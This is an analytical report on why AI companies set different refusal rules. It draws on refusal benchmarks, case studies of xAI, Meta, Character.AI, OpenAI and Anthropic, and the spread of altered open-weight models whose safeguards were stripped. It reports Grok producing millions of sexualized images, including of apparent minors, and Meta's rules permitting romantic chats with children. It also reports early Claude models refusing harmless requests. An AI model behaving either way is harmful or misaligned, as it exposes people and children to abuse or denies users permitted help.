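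The way the models were accessed may also explain some of the low refusal rates. In a side test on five models, Weidener and colleagues tried four other system instructions, including one that told the model to refuse when in doubt. The refusal rates of the two Claude models changed by at most 7 percentage points, while those of the models from Amazon, Mistral and DeepSeek changed by 27 to 87. A business that builds on Amazon's model can make it much stricter by adding a sentence or two to the instructions. Amazon's rate may be low because the company lets its customers decide how strict the model should be, and they then take some of the blame if something goes wrong.

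### Political speech

The reputational explanation should fit political speech better. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published in July 2026, compares ten models from six developers. The Board reviews content decisions on Meta's platforms and gets its money from an independent trust that Meta paid into. One of the ten models was Meta's.

In March 2026, the Board sent each model seven kinds of request about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places, including China, Thailand and Saudi Arabia, enforce laws against criticizing the authorities. The other five, including the United States, Chile and Japan, either have no such laws or rarely enforce them. Two of the seven kinds were requests for a protest flyer and for a satirical poem. On average, the models refused 14% of these requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive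 ones, even though the requests came from Australia, where such criticism is legal. The table gives the rates for eight of the models.

| Model | Developer | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
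| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |

Meta's model, Google's stronger model and DeepSeek's two models had nearly the same refusal rates, although Meta and Google are much larger than DeepSeek. Google's two models differed by 30 points on the restrictive places. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest refusal rate of the eight models, but Anthropic had already released several successors to it by then.

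The Board also asked for yes-or-no opinions, such as whether a leader was doing a good job. A company worried about its reputation has a reason to avoid these questions, because a model's answer can look like the company's own view. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Flash refused most often, while Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4 Fast and both DeepSeek models almost never refused. Google's result here fits the claim that larger companies' models refuse more, but Meta's does not.

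A single ranking of models by strictness can mislead. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, wrote every flyer and poem but was among the most reluctant to give an opinion. It refused 72% of requests for material that justified or depicted violence against the authorities, the lowest rate of any model tested. Grok 4 Fast refused 73%, and the other models all refused more than 90%.

The Oversight Board used cloud services with their optional filters switched off, so it tested the models rather than the consumer chatbots. If a large company puts most of its caution into filters, this kind of test will miss it. There is some evidence that Google did this. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models by asking them to describe 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. Among the Western models, Gemini with its default filters refused most often.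 Gemini with the adjustable filters off refused much less, but it was a different version, so the filters may not account for the whole gap. Mistral's model, from one of the smallest companies in the comparison, refused second most often among the Western models. Some of the responses counted as refusals only stated that the model had no information about the person.

The best support for the claim comes from consumer apps. For Gizmodo's 2024 article *We Tested AI Censorship*, Zeff and Germain put 20 controversial questions to five chatbots. Gemini, from Google, the largest of the five companies, refused the most, at 10. ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI refused the same three, which were about popular pornography sites, hotwiring a car and extracting the drug DMT. Grok, from the newest company, then a young startup, refused none.

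But Meta's chatbot was no stricter than Anthropic's, and the test came only about five weeks after the scandal over Gemini's historical images, when Gemini would not even say where Gaza is. Zeff and Germain expected this caution to fade with the controversy. Their result is good evidence that a large company can react to a scandal by refusing more, but weaker evidence that large companies are stricter in ordinary times, particularly since Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama had found high refusal rates at both large and small companies earlier that year.

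### Government rules

Chinese models show most clearly that something other than size can drive refusals. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, most of them in 100 separate conversations. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8%.

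Among the Chinese models, refusal rates did not rise with company size. BaiChuan, from a startup of the same name, refused 60% of the time. DeepSeek refused about 36%. Ernie Bot refused 32%, although its developer, Baidu, is one of the country's largest internet companies and, like Google, has a search engine to protect.

Pan and Xu suspect the cause is regulation. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required companies to pass a security assessment before offering an AI service to the public, and have forbidden content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. The regulator can fine a company or shut it down. A startup with a single product has as much reason to obey as Baidu, and perhaps more, since a shutdown would end its business.

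Pan and Xu also tested other explanations. The language of the question made some difference to refusals, but much less than the country where the developer was based, which suggests that the models had not merely absorbed censorship from Chinese text. The gap between the Chinese models and the others shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply less capable or more timid in general. ChatGLM had the lowest refusal rate of the four Chinese models. That could be because it came out before the rules took effect, or because of its academic origins. Most of the models date from 2023, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that the rules caused the refusals.

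The legal explanation also applies only to some subjects. A Chinese company's legal duty to avoid certain political topics doesn't require it to refuse questions about proteins. On the benign biology prompts in RefusalBench, Weidener and colleagues found no detectable difference between American and Asian developers, though they tested so few models that they could have missed a moderate one. Among the Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi refused nearly all of these prompts, while DeepSeek's models answered nearly all of them.

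### Sexual and offensive content

For sexual content, the available comparison is between companies closer in size. *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'? (2025)* describes how models responded to roleplay prompts ranging from planning a date to explicit sexual scenes. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused all of them in much the same way, including the request to plan a date. OpenAI's GPT-4o went along with the romantic prompts, responded inconsistently to more suggestive ones and refused the explicit ones.

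OpenAI had far more users than Anthropic and a much better-known brand that a scandal could damage. If larger companies' models were stricter, GPT-4o should have been the stricter of the two. But one pair of models is too little to establish a pattern, and both are now old.

The political tests partly cover offensive speech, such as insults and slurs. The best evidence on offensive speech comes from a comparison within a single company.

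### The same company on two access paths

A developer's brand is more visible in its own chatbot than in software that someone else builds on its API. If companies restrict their models to protect their brands, they should restrict the chatbot more. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dual Standards* with 100 sensitive statements and questions about religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and gender, and other subjects such as violence and drugs. In October 2025 they entered each one into the Gemini and ChatGPT websites and sent it through the two companies' APIs. Judges then compared the website and API answers and decided which was more moderated, counting warnings and evasions as well as refusals.

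The table shows how many of the 100 pairs each judge put in each group. The judges rated the rest as equally moderated or not moderated at all, except for a few on which the human judges could not decide.

| Judge | Gemini: website stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: website stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two human researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
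| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

All three rows show stricter websites, but the size of the difference varies greatly. The human judges, who worked together and were among the study's authors, found a net difference of only two statements in 100 for each company. With Claude Haiku as the judge, the difference for ChatGPT was 73, and Haiku's verdicts on ChatGPT matched the humans' for only 14% of the statements.

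A separate program that classified each answer individually also marked more of ChatGPT's answers as moderated on the website (86%) than through the API (26%). Gemini showed the opposite pattern, with 78% on the website and 89% through the API. The evidence that consumer chatbots are stricter than their APIs is therefore suggestive for ChatGPT and weak for Gemini.

Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that the companies are protecting their reputations on the websites, which are more public than the APIs. The gap could have other causes. Teenagers use the websites, and companies have legal duties to the consumers they serve directly. Developers who use an API can add their own filters and agree to terms about what they build. The websites also come with system instructions that outsiders can't see, which may change an answer's tone for reasons unrelated to risk. ChatGPT's answers were about twice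 as long on the website as on the API, while Gemini's were shorter on the website, so the websites and APIs differ in more than their safeguards.

The results by subject hint at which explanation is right. With GPT-4o as the judge, Gemini's website was stricter than its API seven times as often as the API was stricter than the website for sexuality and gender, and twice as often for politics. There was no difference for hate speech. For violence, drugs and similar subjects, the API was stricter more often.

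Few chatbot answers hurt a company's image more than a racist one, so if the gap came from concern for reputation, it should be clear for hate speech. The gap was largest for sexuality, which fits better with companies protecting younger users. The politics result fits better with concern for reputation, because companies have less reason to keep political questions from teenagers. However, each subject had only 20 statements, and both paths may already have been so strict about hate speech that there was little room for a gap.

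A more decisive test would compare ordinary accounts with accounts of verified adults on the same website. If the concern is minors, the extra strictness should disappear for verified adults. If the concern is reputation, most of the strictness should remain, since an adult can post a screenshot as easily as a teenager can. Lipphardt and colleagues tested only Google and OpenAI, so their results can't show whether the gap grows with company size. Researchers would also need to measure it at small companies.

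### Why the comparisons can't isolate size

These tests cover few companies. RefusalBench has 13,389 judged answers, but they come from only 13 developers, so the sample size for a question about companies is 13. With a sample that small, a correlation between company size and refusal would have to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A moderate effect of size could therefore exist but go undetected in these data.

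When Weidener and colleagues allowed only for variation between prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the estimate of 21 for Anthropic ran from about 15 to 30. It widened to about 6 to 78 when they allowed for the answers coming from just 18 models.

The models also change while researchers are studying them. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that repeatedly asks models to reproduce the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5 began to refuse two pages about abortion, raising its refusal rate on that subject from 0% to 20%. OpenAI announced neither change. Its size and reputation stayed the same throughout those weeks, so audits two weeks apart could have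 ranked it quite differently.

Comparisons across developers also often mix models of different ages. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books (2026)* compares GPT-4o, from 2024, with five models from 2025. If OpenAI's model differs from the others in such a test, its age is as plausible a cause as its developer.

Refusal rates from different tests are not comparable, because the tests use different prompts and define refusal differently. In the AI Watchman data, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%, but about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text. Without those, its rate would also be about 1.2%. DeepSeek refused 2.5% of pages overall in English and 2.7% in Chinese, but it refused 31% of the pages on subjects that China censors, while GPT-5 refused 0.4% of them. A different mix of pages would have put the two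 companies' rates much closer together or much further apart.

A harder problem than choosing prompts is that companies of different sizes also differ in other ways. Google is larger than Mistral, but it is also older and American, runs a search engine and sells to different customers. Any of these differences could affect how its models behave, and a comparison at one moment can't separate their effects from the effect of size, however good its prompts are.

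Following the same company through a change in size would remove many of these differences. When SpaceX bought xAI, researchers could have tested whether Grok became stricter by sending it the same prompts every week before and after the deal. Dai and colleagues had a system that could do this, but they had set it up only for OpenAI and DeepSeek.

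## Why companies of similar size set different rules

Moonshot and Mistral are both startups, yet their models scored near opposite ends of the range on the biology test. A company's behavior policy can change while its size stays the same, depending on what the product is sold as, who pays for it, who controls the company, what governments demand and what the developer believes about danger.

Conviction is the hardest of these to observe. A company acts on conviction when it follows its own view of what is harmful or right, even where no outsider would notice. A company that fears embarrassment may write the same rule as one that fears doing harm, and give the same reasons for it. But a company acting on conviction should set its rule before anyone complains and keep it even when doing so costs money. A company protecting its reputation is more likely to tighten its rules after a problem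 becomes public, and mainly where people can see the change.

### xAI: fewer refusals as a selling point

xAI started in 2023 in a market that OpenAI already led, and it sold Grok as the less filtered alternative. It advertised from the outset that Grok would "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems", a line that Virginia's attorney general later quoted in a lawsuit, as Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reported for the Associated Press. A company that sells permissiveness gains more from loosening its model than a rival of the same size would, because a refusal takes away what its customers came for.

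*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post article by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, describes how this worked inside xAI. From May 2025, Musk pressed staff to raise "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spent talking to Grok. xAI had originally told several teams to skip sexual material when reviewing data so that Grok would not learn to produce it, but it had relaxed this instruction by that summer. One person who worked on the image generator estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of requests to "undress" someone. Safety staff at X, the social network xAI then owned, repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal images of children or celebrities. For most of 2025, xAI's own AI safety team had two or three people, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens.

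In December 2025, xAI let everyone with an X account edit pictures with Grok. On 31 December, Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and users began asking Grok's public account to do the same to photographs of women and children. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis, that the account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. The Times and two nonprofits, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and AI Forensics, each estimated how many of Grok's images were sexualized.

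| Who counted | Images examined | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The New York Times | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualized images of women, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualized images of women, men or children, or about 3 million in 11 days |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |

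The counts differ partly because the groups looked for different things. The 2% in AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers every picture of a person who looked that young, sexual or not.

The most widely repeated figure, 23,000 sexualized images of children, is an estimate based on 101 such images in the Center's sample. The Center applied that rate, about 0.5%, to the 4.6 million images that Grok made in the period, a total given in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Because 101 is a small count, chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, though even 19,000 is a very large number for 11 days. The Center also counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualized, so some of the images may have been legal. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s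 Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse, which is a stronger claim than the sample can support.

X limited Grok's image tools to paying users on 8 January. On 14 January it stopped Grok's public account from making pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found a week later that Grok's separate app and website still produced sexual images in private. xAI said it would restrict the app only in places where such images are illegal, and Siddiqui and colleagues reported that users in the United States could still make them.

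Governments moved quickly at first. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, according to its *Freedom of Information request*. California's attorney general and the European Commission also opened investigations. *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) reports that French authorities searched X's offices in Paris on 3 February, and that Washington had largely stood aside.

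The investigations have been slower to finish. In October, Ofcom moved to deciding whether X had broken the law, and by then X had tightened its age checks, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November. The Commission's case was still open in early December, when an EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect. Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of the three annual reports it had filed under EU law on the risks of its service.

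xAI, which has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, says that it acted promptly and that "bad actors" misused its tool. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man whom it accused of making child abuse images with Grok, while it was itself a defendant in cases that blamed the company, as told in Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*.

The scandal may also have attracted users to Grok. Average daily downloads of the app were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December, and Grok rose into the top 10 of Apple's ranking of free apps, from dozens of places below ChatGPT. Publicity about the images was probably one reason, though Musk was promoting a new Grok model in the same weeks. For a product sold as edgy, an outcry can work partly as advertising, which reduces the harm the company can expect from a scandal.

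Musk has long said that rival chatbots are too censored, and this view may well explain why Grok answers political questions that others avoid. Outside pressure explains the image restrictions better than his views do. The company's own staff had warned it for months, but it acted only after a global outcry, and it first restricted the account that everyone could see. Some of the pressure was legal, since the later limits followed national law.

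### Meta: rules that nobody outside had seen

Meta's chatbot rules suggest that having more to lose doesn't necessarily make a company stricter. Its advertisers and the parents of its users could both punish it for being careless with children. In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz reported for Reuters, in *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids*, on an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out what Meta's chatbots could do. It listed "romantic or sensual" conversation with a child as acceptable, but prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

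In the same rules, Meta was careful about other embarrassments. If a user asked for a picture of Taylor Swift topless and covering herself with her hands, the document suggested showing her with an enormous fish instead. Meta had evidently thought about pictures that might spread online, but a private chat with a teenager becomes public only if someone shares it.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages on children erroneous, and said it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. US Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the next day, and 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about children's safety later that month. By the end of August, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to have romantic conversations or discuss self-harm with teenagers, and that it would limit which AI characters teenagers could use. In October it announced parental controls.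 In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters altogether while it built a new version.

Who controls the company helps explain the original rules. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes, so investors and directors can't overrule him. Horwitz also reported, citing people who had worked at Meta, that Zuckerberg had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Musk has the same kind of control over SpaceX. A founder who wants growth and can't be outvoted may accept a risk that a board answerable to shareholders would refuse.

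Concern for its reputation explains Meta's changes well. If Meta had acted out of conviction, it would have had the same reason to remove the passages before a reporter called. But the threat to its reputation did not stop its staff from approving the passages. Exposed value affects a rule only if the people who write the rule expect outsiders to find out about it.

### Character.AI: lawsuits and regulators

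Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on LaMDA at Google, left in 2021 because the company would not release it, and founded Character.AI. Shazeer later said that large companies had "too much brand risk" to launch anything fun. Character.AI opened its service to the public in September 2022 and let users talk to invented characters, including romantic ones.

Its early rules banned pornography, and it filtered the characters' replies, which many users resented. But in most countries it admitted anyone aged 13 or over, relied on the age users gave, and at first had few protections against users becoming dependent on a character.

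In February 2024, a 14-year-old in Florida, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after months of intense conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued in October 2024. The day she sued, the company announced new safety measures: a notice after an hour of use, changes to reduce sensitive content for minors, and more prompts pointing users to a suicide prevention line. Two families in Texas sued in December, and within days the company described a separate, more conservative model for users under 18.

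More families sued in September 2025, and the US Federal Trade Commission demanded information from Character.AI and six other companies about how their chatbots affect children. On 28 October, two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The next day, Character.AI said it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, with a limit of two hours a day until then. It cited news reports and questions from regulators. Its chief executive said that minors made up less than 10% of users, so the company risked losing only a small part of its audience.

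Each of these steps came soon after a lawsuit or a threat of regulation. The company may have wanted to protect teenagers, but it had known since 2022 that they used the service. Fear of lawsuits and regulation explains the timing better than conviction or concern for its reputation alone.

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with several of the families. Google had avoided releasing a companion chatbot under its own name, but the plaintiffs sued it too because in 2024 it had paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its founders.

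Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December the company said that a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval, and that accounts of users under 18 would not be transferred. It is hard to judge from outside how much the lawsuits contributed to the failure, compared with the loss of young users or weak revenue. But the price shows how little a startup may have left for people it has harmed, which is the judgment-proof problem. Although the company's early laxity fits that theory, its later restrictions show that lawsuits can make a small company stricter too, once the claims are large enough to threaten its survival.

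### OpenAI: who would pay for erotica

OpenAI has repeatedly moved toward allowing sexual content for adults and then held back. In February 2025 it revised the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, to permit erotica in some contexts it had previously ruled out. The Decoder reported that the revision came with plans for a "grown-up mode". OpenAI was already the best-known AI company in the world, and it was loosening its rules as it grew.

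In 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave reasons both for restricting sexual content and for allowing it. In August he told the interviewer Cleo Abram that OpenAI had not put a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT, citing this as a choice that was good for the world but not for winning. In October he announced a plan to allow erotica for verified adults, saying the company should "treat adult users like adults" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). When critics objected, he answered that OpenAI was not the world's "moral police" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

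OpenAI planned the feature for December 2025, then for early 2026, and in March 2026 put it on hold with no new date. *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), a Next Web article that draws on a Financial Times report, gives several reasons. Models trained on data that included sexual material also produced scenes of illegal acts, which were hard to filter out. Advisers warned that users could form unhealthy attachments. OpenAI's system for estimating age was wrong about roughly 10% of the time. That figure includes both adults mistaken for minors and minors mistaken for adults, and only the second error would expose children to the content.

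Investors preferred tools for businesses and asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". Their reasoning matches the loosening rule almost exactly, since they weighed a small extra profit against a large exposed value. xAI faced the same choice but had fewer business customers to lose and a stronger need to attract attention, and it made the opposite decision.

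The account comes from people who spoke anonymously to the Financial Times, and The Next Web says only that the investors' objection may have been decisive. OpenAI was also facing at least eight lawsuits that linked ChatGPT to users' deaths. The company's stated reason was that it wanted long-term research on sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

As of September 2026, ChatGPT's adult-content option still had no launch date and the chatbot still restricted erotica, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). But in its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, OpenAI still promises products that "maximize helpfulness and freedom, while ensuring safety".

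OpenAI said it favored loosening the restriction, but kept it because of technical problems, legal risk and the influence of its customers and investors. Of the five companies, OpenAI best fits the reputational account. Even so, its customers and investors mattered more than its size, since an equally large company that made its money from adult entertainment would have had little reason to keep the restriction.

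### Anthropic: strict before it had a brand to protect

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted to put more weight on safety. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in mid-2022, before ChatGPT came out, and chose not to release it. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has said that he did not want to set off a race. Google was also holding back LaMDA at the time, but Anthropic had no product and was little known, so fear of damaging an established brand can't explain its choice.

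Early versions of Claude were notorious for declining harmless requests. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it admitted that previous models had often refused unnecessarily. It has loosened some rules since, but its models still rank among the strictest in biology in the latest tests. Over this period, the company's valuation grew from almost nothing to hundreds of billions of dollars, with no clear rise in strictness.

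Reputation could still matter as a selling point. Anthropic sells safety to cautious businesses and uses it to recruit researchers, so strictness is part of what it offers, much as looseness is part of what xAI offers. When a company's stated belief also helps it sell, acting on that belief is weak evidence of its motive, and a restriction that loses it money is better evidence.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons is the best example. Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 and was willing to support most military and intelligence work. The government gave it until 27 February 2026 to drop its limits on those two uses. Anthropic refused and lost its federal business. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night and said it contained similar limits.

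The government made the supply-chain designation twice, under two laws. A federal court in California ruled in August that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. The government punished Anthropic for keeping a restriction, whereas governments had pushed xAI and Character.AI to be stricter.

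A firm protecting its revenue would probably have given in, so conviction better explains Anthropic's refusal. The evidence is not conclusive, because many people admired the decision, and Claude became the top free app in Apple's US App Store the day after the deadline. Anthropic may have hoped for some of that goodwill, but could hardly have counted on it to outweigh a ban across the federal government.

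Other decisions by Anthropic are less clear evidence of conviction. In February 2026, it dropped an earlier commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind. In June it reversed some restrictions after researchers objected. A well-meaning developer might reverse a rule it came to see as a mistake, but Anthropic also had a practical reason to do so, since researchers are customers and potential recruits whose good opinion it needs.

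In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted this. Pausing without a scandal is consistent with conviction, especially since it gives competitors time to win customers. But Anthropic was also selling shares to the public on the strength of its reputation for safety, and a six-week delay is a small sacrifice. The length of the pause on releases will be better evidence of the motive than the announcement.

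### Evidence that would separate the motives

Records written before a scandal are the most useful, because nobody wrote them as a defense. Meta's rulebook and the accounts of xAI's former staff show what those companies tolerated when they thought few people were looking. The lawsuits by Virginia and Oregon could uncover more such records. If xAI's managers turned down a safeguard because it would reduce usage, the state's account of the scandal would be stronger. If they believed the existing filters worked, the failure would look more like carelessness.

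Researchers could also repeat the comparison of access paths after a scandal by sending the same requests every day to a company's public account, private app and API. A company worried about appearances would tighten the public account first, as happened with Grok, while one worried about the harm would block it on every path where it occurs. Technical delays could produce the same gap for a few days, but are unlikely to explain one that lasts for months.

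If OpenAI's age checks become reliable and its research finds little harm in erotic chat between adults and a model, but it still declines to launch the feature, the likely reason is concern for its image or its business customers. Anthropic's motives would be easier to judge if it published how good its filters must be before releases resume. If it then kept to that standard while a rival took its customers, reputation would be a poor explanation for the pause. If it resumed releases as soon as a competitor pulled ahead, with the filters little changed, conviction would be a poor explanation.

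## Open-weight models and who answers for their behavior

xAI, Meta and Character.AI could change their products after a scandal because they ran the products themselves. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up much of that control. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019, to run more safety tests. Sam Altman explained that once weights are out, "they can’t be pulled back", as Gizmodo (2025) reported. Aidan Clark, who led the research, wrote that "This one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

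### One model's path from developer to user

Mistral published the weights of its model Mistral-Small-24B. Venice.ai, which sells access to both mainstream and unrestricted models, commissioned an outside developer to make a version that rarely refuses, and reported a refusal rate of 2.2%. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 73 repackaged copies of this version that other people had posted on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, many in formats suited to ordinary computers. It also found 77 projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used either this version or Venice's service. They included coding assistants and at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot for cybercriminals. 10a Labs did not measure whether any of these copies or projects caused harm.

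| Step | Safeguards it can add | Safeguards it can remove | Whose name appears if something goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer (Mistral) | Safety training, and filters on its own service | Its own | Mistral's, if the unaltered model misbehaves |
| Person who alters the model | Further safety training | The refusals that the developer trained in | An account name, often a pseudonym |
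| Model-sharing site (Hugging Face) | Bans, warnings and access checks | Its own | The site's, once someone finds the copies |
| Hosting company (Venice) | Filters, monitoring and account bans | Its own, and it can choose to offer an altered model | The host's |
| App | Instructions, filters and age checks | Its own, and any that the host makes optional | The app's |
| User | None that bind anyone else | All of them, by running an altered copy at home | The user's, if anyone identifies them |

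Mistral can't reverse anything that happens below the first row. The hosting company is in the best position to stop misuse, because it sees the requests and can close accounts. Most hosts seem to avoid altered models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found only one among 529 on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for access to models. But a user with a good enough computer can run an altered model without a host.

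Hugging Face can delete a model from its site, but not the copies people have already made. One account posted 936 repackaged models before disappearing from the site, and 10a Labs reports that copies of them remain elsewhere. After Civitai banned models that imitate real people, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

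### How much of the blame reaches the developer

The rule for when to loosen a model needs another factor here: b, the share of the blame that reaches the developer. The expected loss becomes

Δq × b × λ × V

The incumbent in the earlier hypothetical example faced an expected loss of $100 million and stood to gain $10 million. If a tenth of the blame reached it, the expected loss would equal the gain, and with any smaller share it should go ahead. But publishing the weights may also make a scandal more likely, because other people can alter the model and the company can't correct a mistake. If that tripled the added chance of a scandal to 6%, the company should go ahead only if less than about 3.3% of the blame reached it.

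Nobody has measured b, but press coverage gives some idea of it. *Unmoderated by Design*, a July 2026 report for AI Forensics (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), has Hugging Face's name in its subtitle. The OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) records that seven of the nine image-editing tools produced fake nudes without users having to get around safeguards, and that the case drew regulators' attention in the EU and Britain. The headlines named the site rather than the models' developers.

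Meta's experience is consistent with this. By September 2025, Sokhansanj had found 4,386 altered versions of its Llama models, but the scandal that led the Senate to investigate Meta that summer was about chatbots in its own apps.

The original developer of an open-weight model can still get some of the blame for altered versions. Venice's model, for example, is called Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition, after the family of altered models it belongs to (Dolphin), the original developer (Mistral) and the company that ordered it (Venice). But an app's makers can leave such names out, so a customer harmed by the app may never learn whose model it runs on. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track.

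### How many altered models there are

Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for terms such as "uncensored" and found 8,608 entries from 1,303 accounts as of 9 September 2025. These entries had at least 43.1 million downloads in total, with figures missing for about a tenth of them. For comparison, Alibaba's unaltered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone had 38.4 million downloads, and the site held more than 2 million models.

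Download counts don't measure how many people use a model, because one person may download it many times and one download can serve many people. The number of entries is also an imperfect count of altered models, because many entries are repackaged copies and the search terms included "roleplay", which can describe a model that nobody altered to remove safeguards.

10a Labs counted 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 repackaged copies published between January 2024 and early March 2026. An AI model sorted the originals from the copies, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgments. About 89 new originals appeared each month until late 2025, when a tool that made alteration much easier came out. Afterwards, about 338 appeared each month. Three accounts published 52% of the copies. In Sokhansanj's data, 20 accounts received 85.8% of the downloads. Action against a few accounts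 could therefore slow the spread of new copies, though it would not recall old ones.

Sokhansanj also tested whether the alterations work by giving 50 unsafe prompts to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. On average, the altered models complied fully or partly 80.0% of the time, compared with 19.2% for the unaltered models. Some prompts tested compliance with Chinese rules on matters such as social stability, so an answer his test counts as unsafe may be lawful speech outside China. Still, the gap is large enough to leave little doubt that alteration removes most refusals.

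### Strict and permissive defaults

A model can be permissive because its developer trained it that way or because someone later removed its safeguards. Tests of unaltered models measure only the developer's choice. In *The Safety Divide*, the Anti-Defamation League, an American organization that fights antisemitism, tested 17 unaltered open models. Its researchers sent each model 10 prompts, 10 times each, and collected 1,700 responses. The prompts included requests for Holocaust denial, instructions for explosives, and the addresses of a city's synagogues and the nearest gun shops.

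ADL combined three measures into a guardrail score, which rises with refusals and falls with harmful content and with evasions such as giving dangerous information "for educational purposes only". The table includes two closed models that ADL tested for comparison.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Guardrail score (out of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | Open | 99 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | Closed | 94 |
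| Phi-4 | Microsoft | Open | 84 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Closed | 75 |
| Gemma-3 | Google | Open | 57 |

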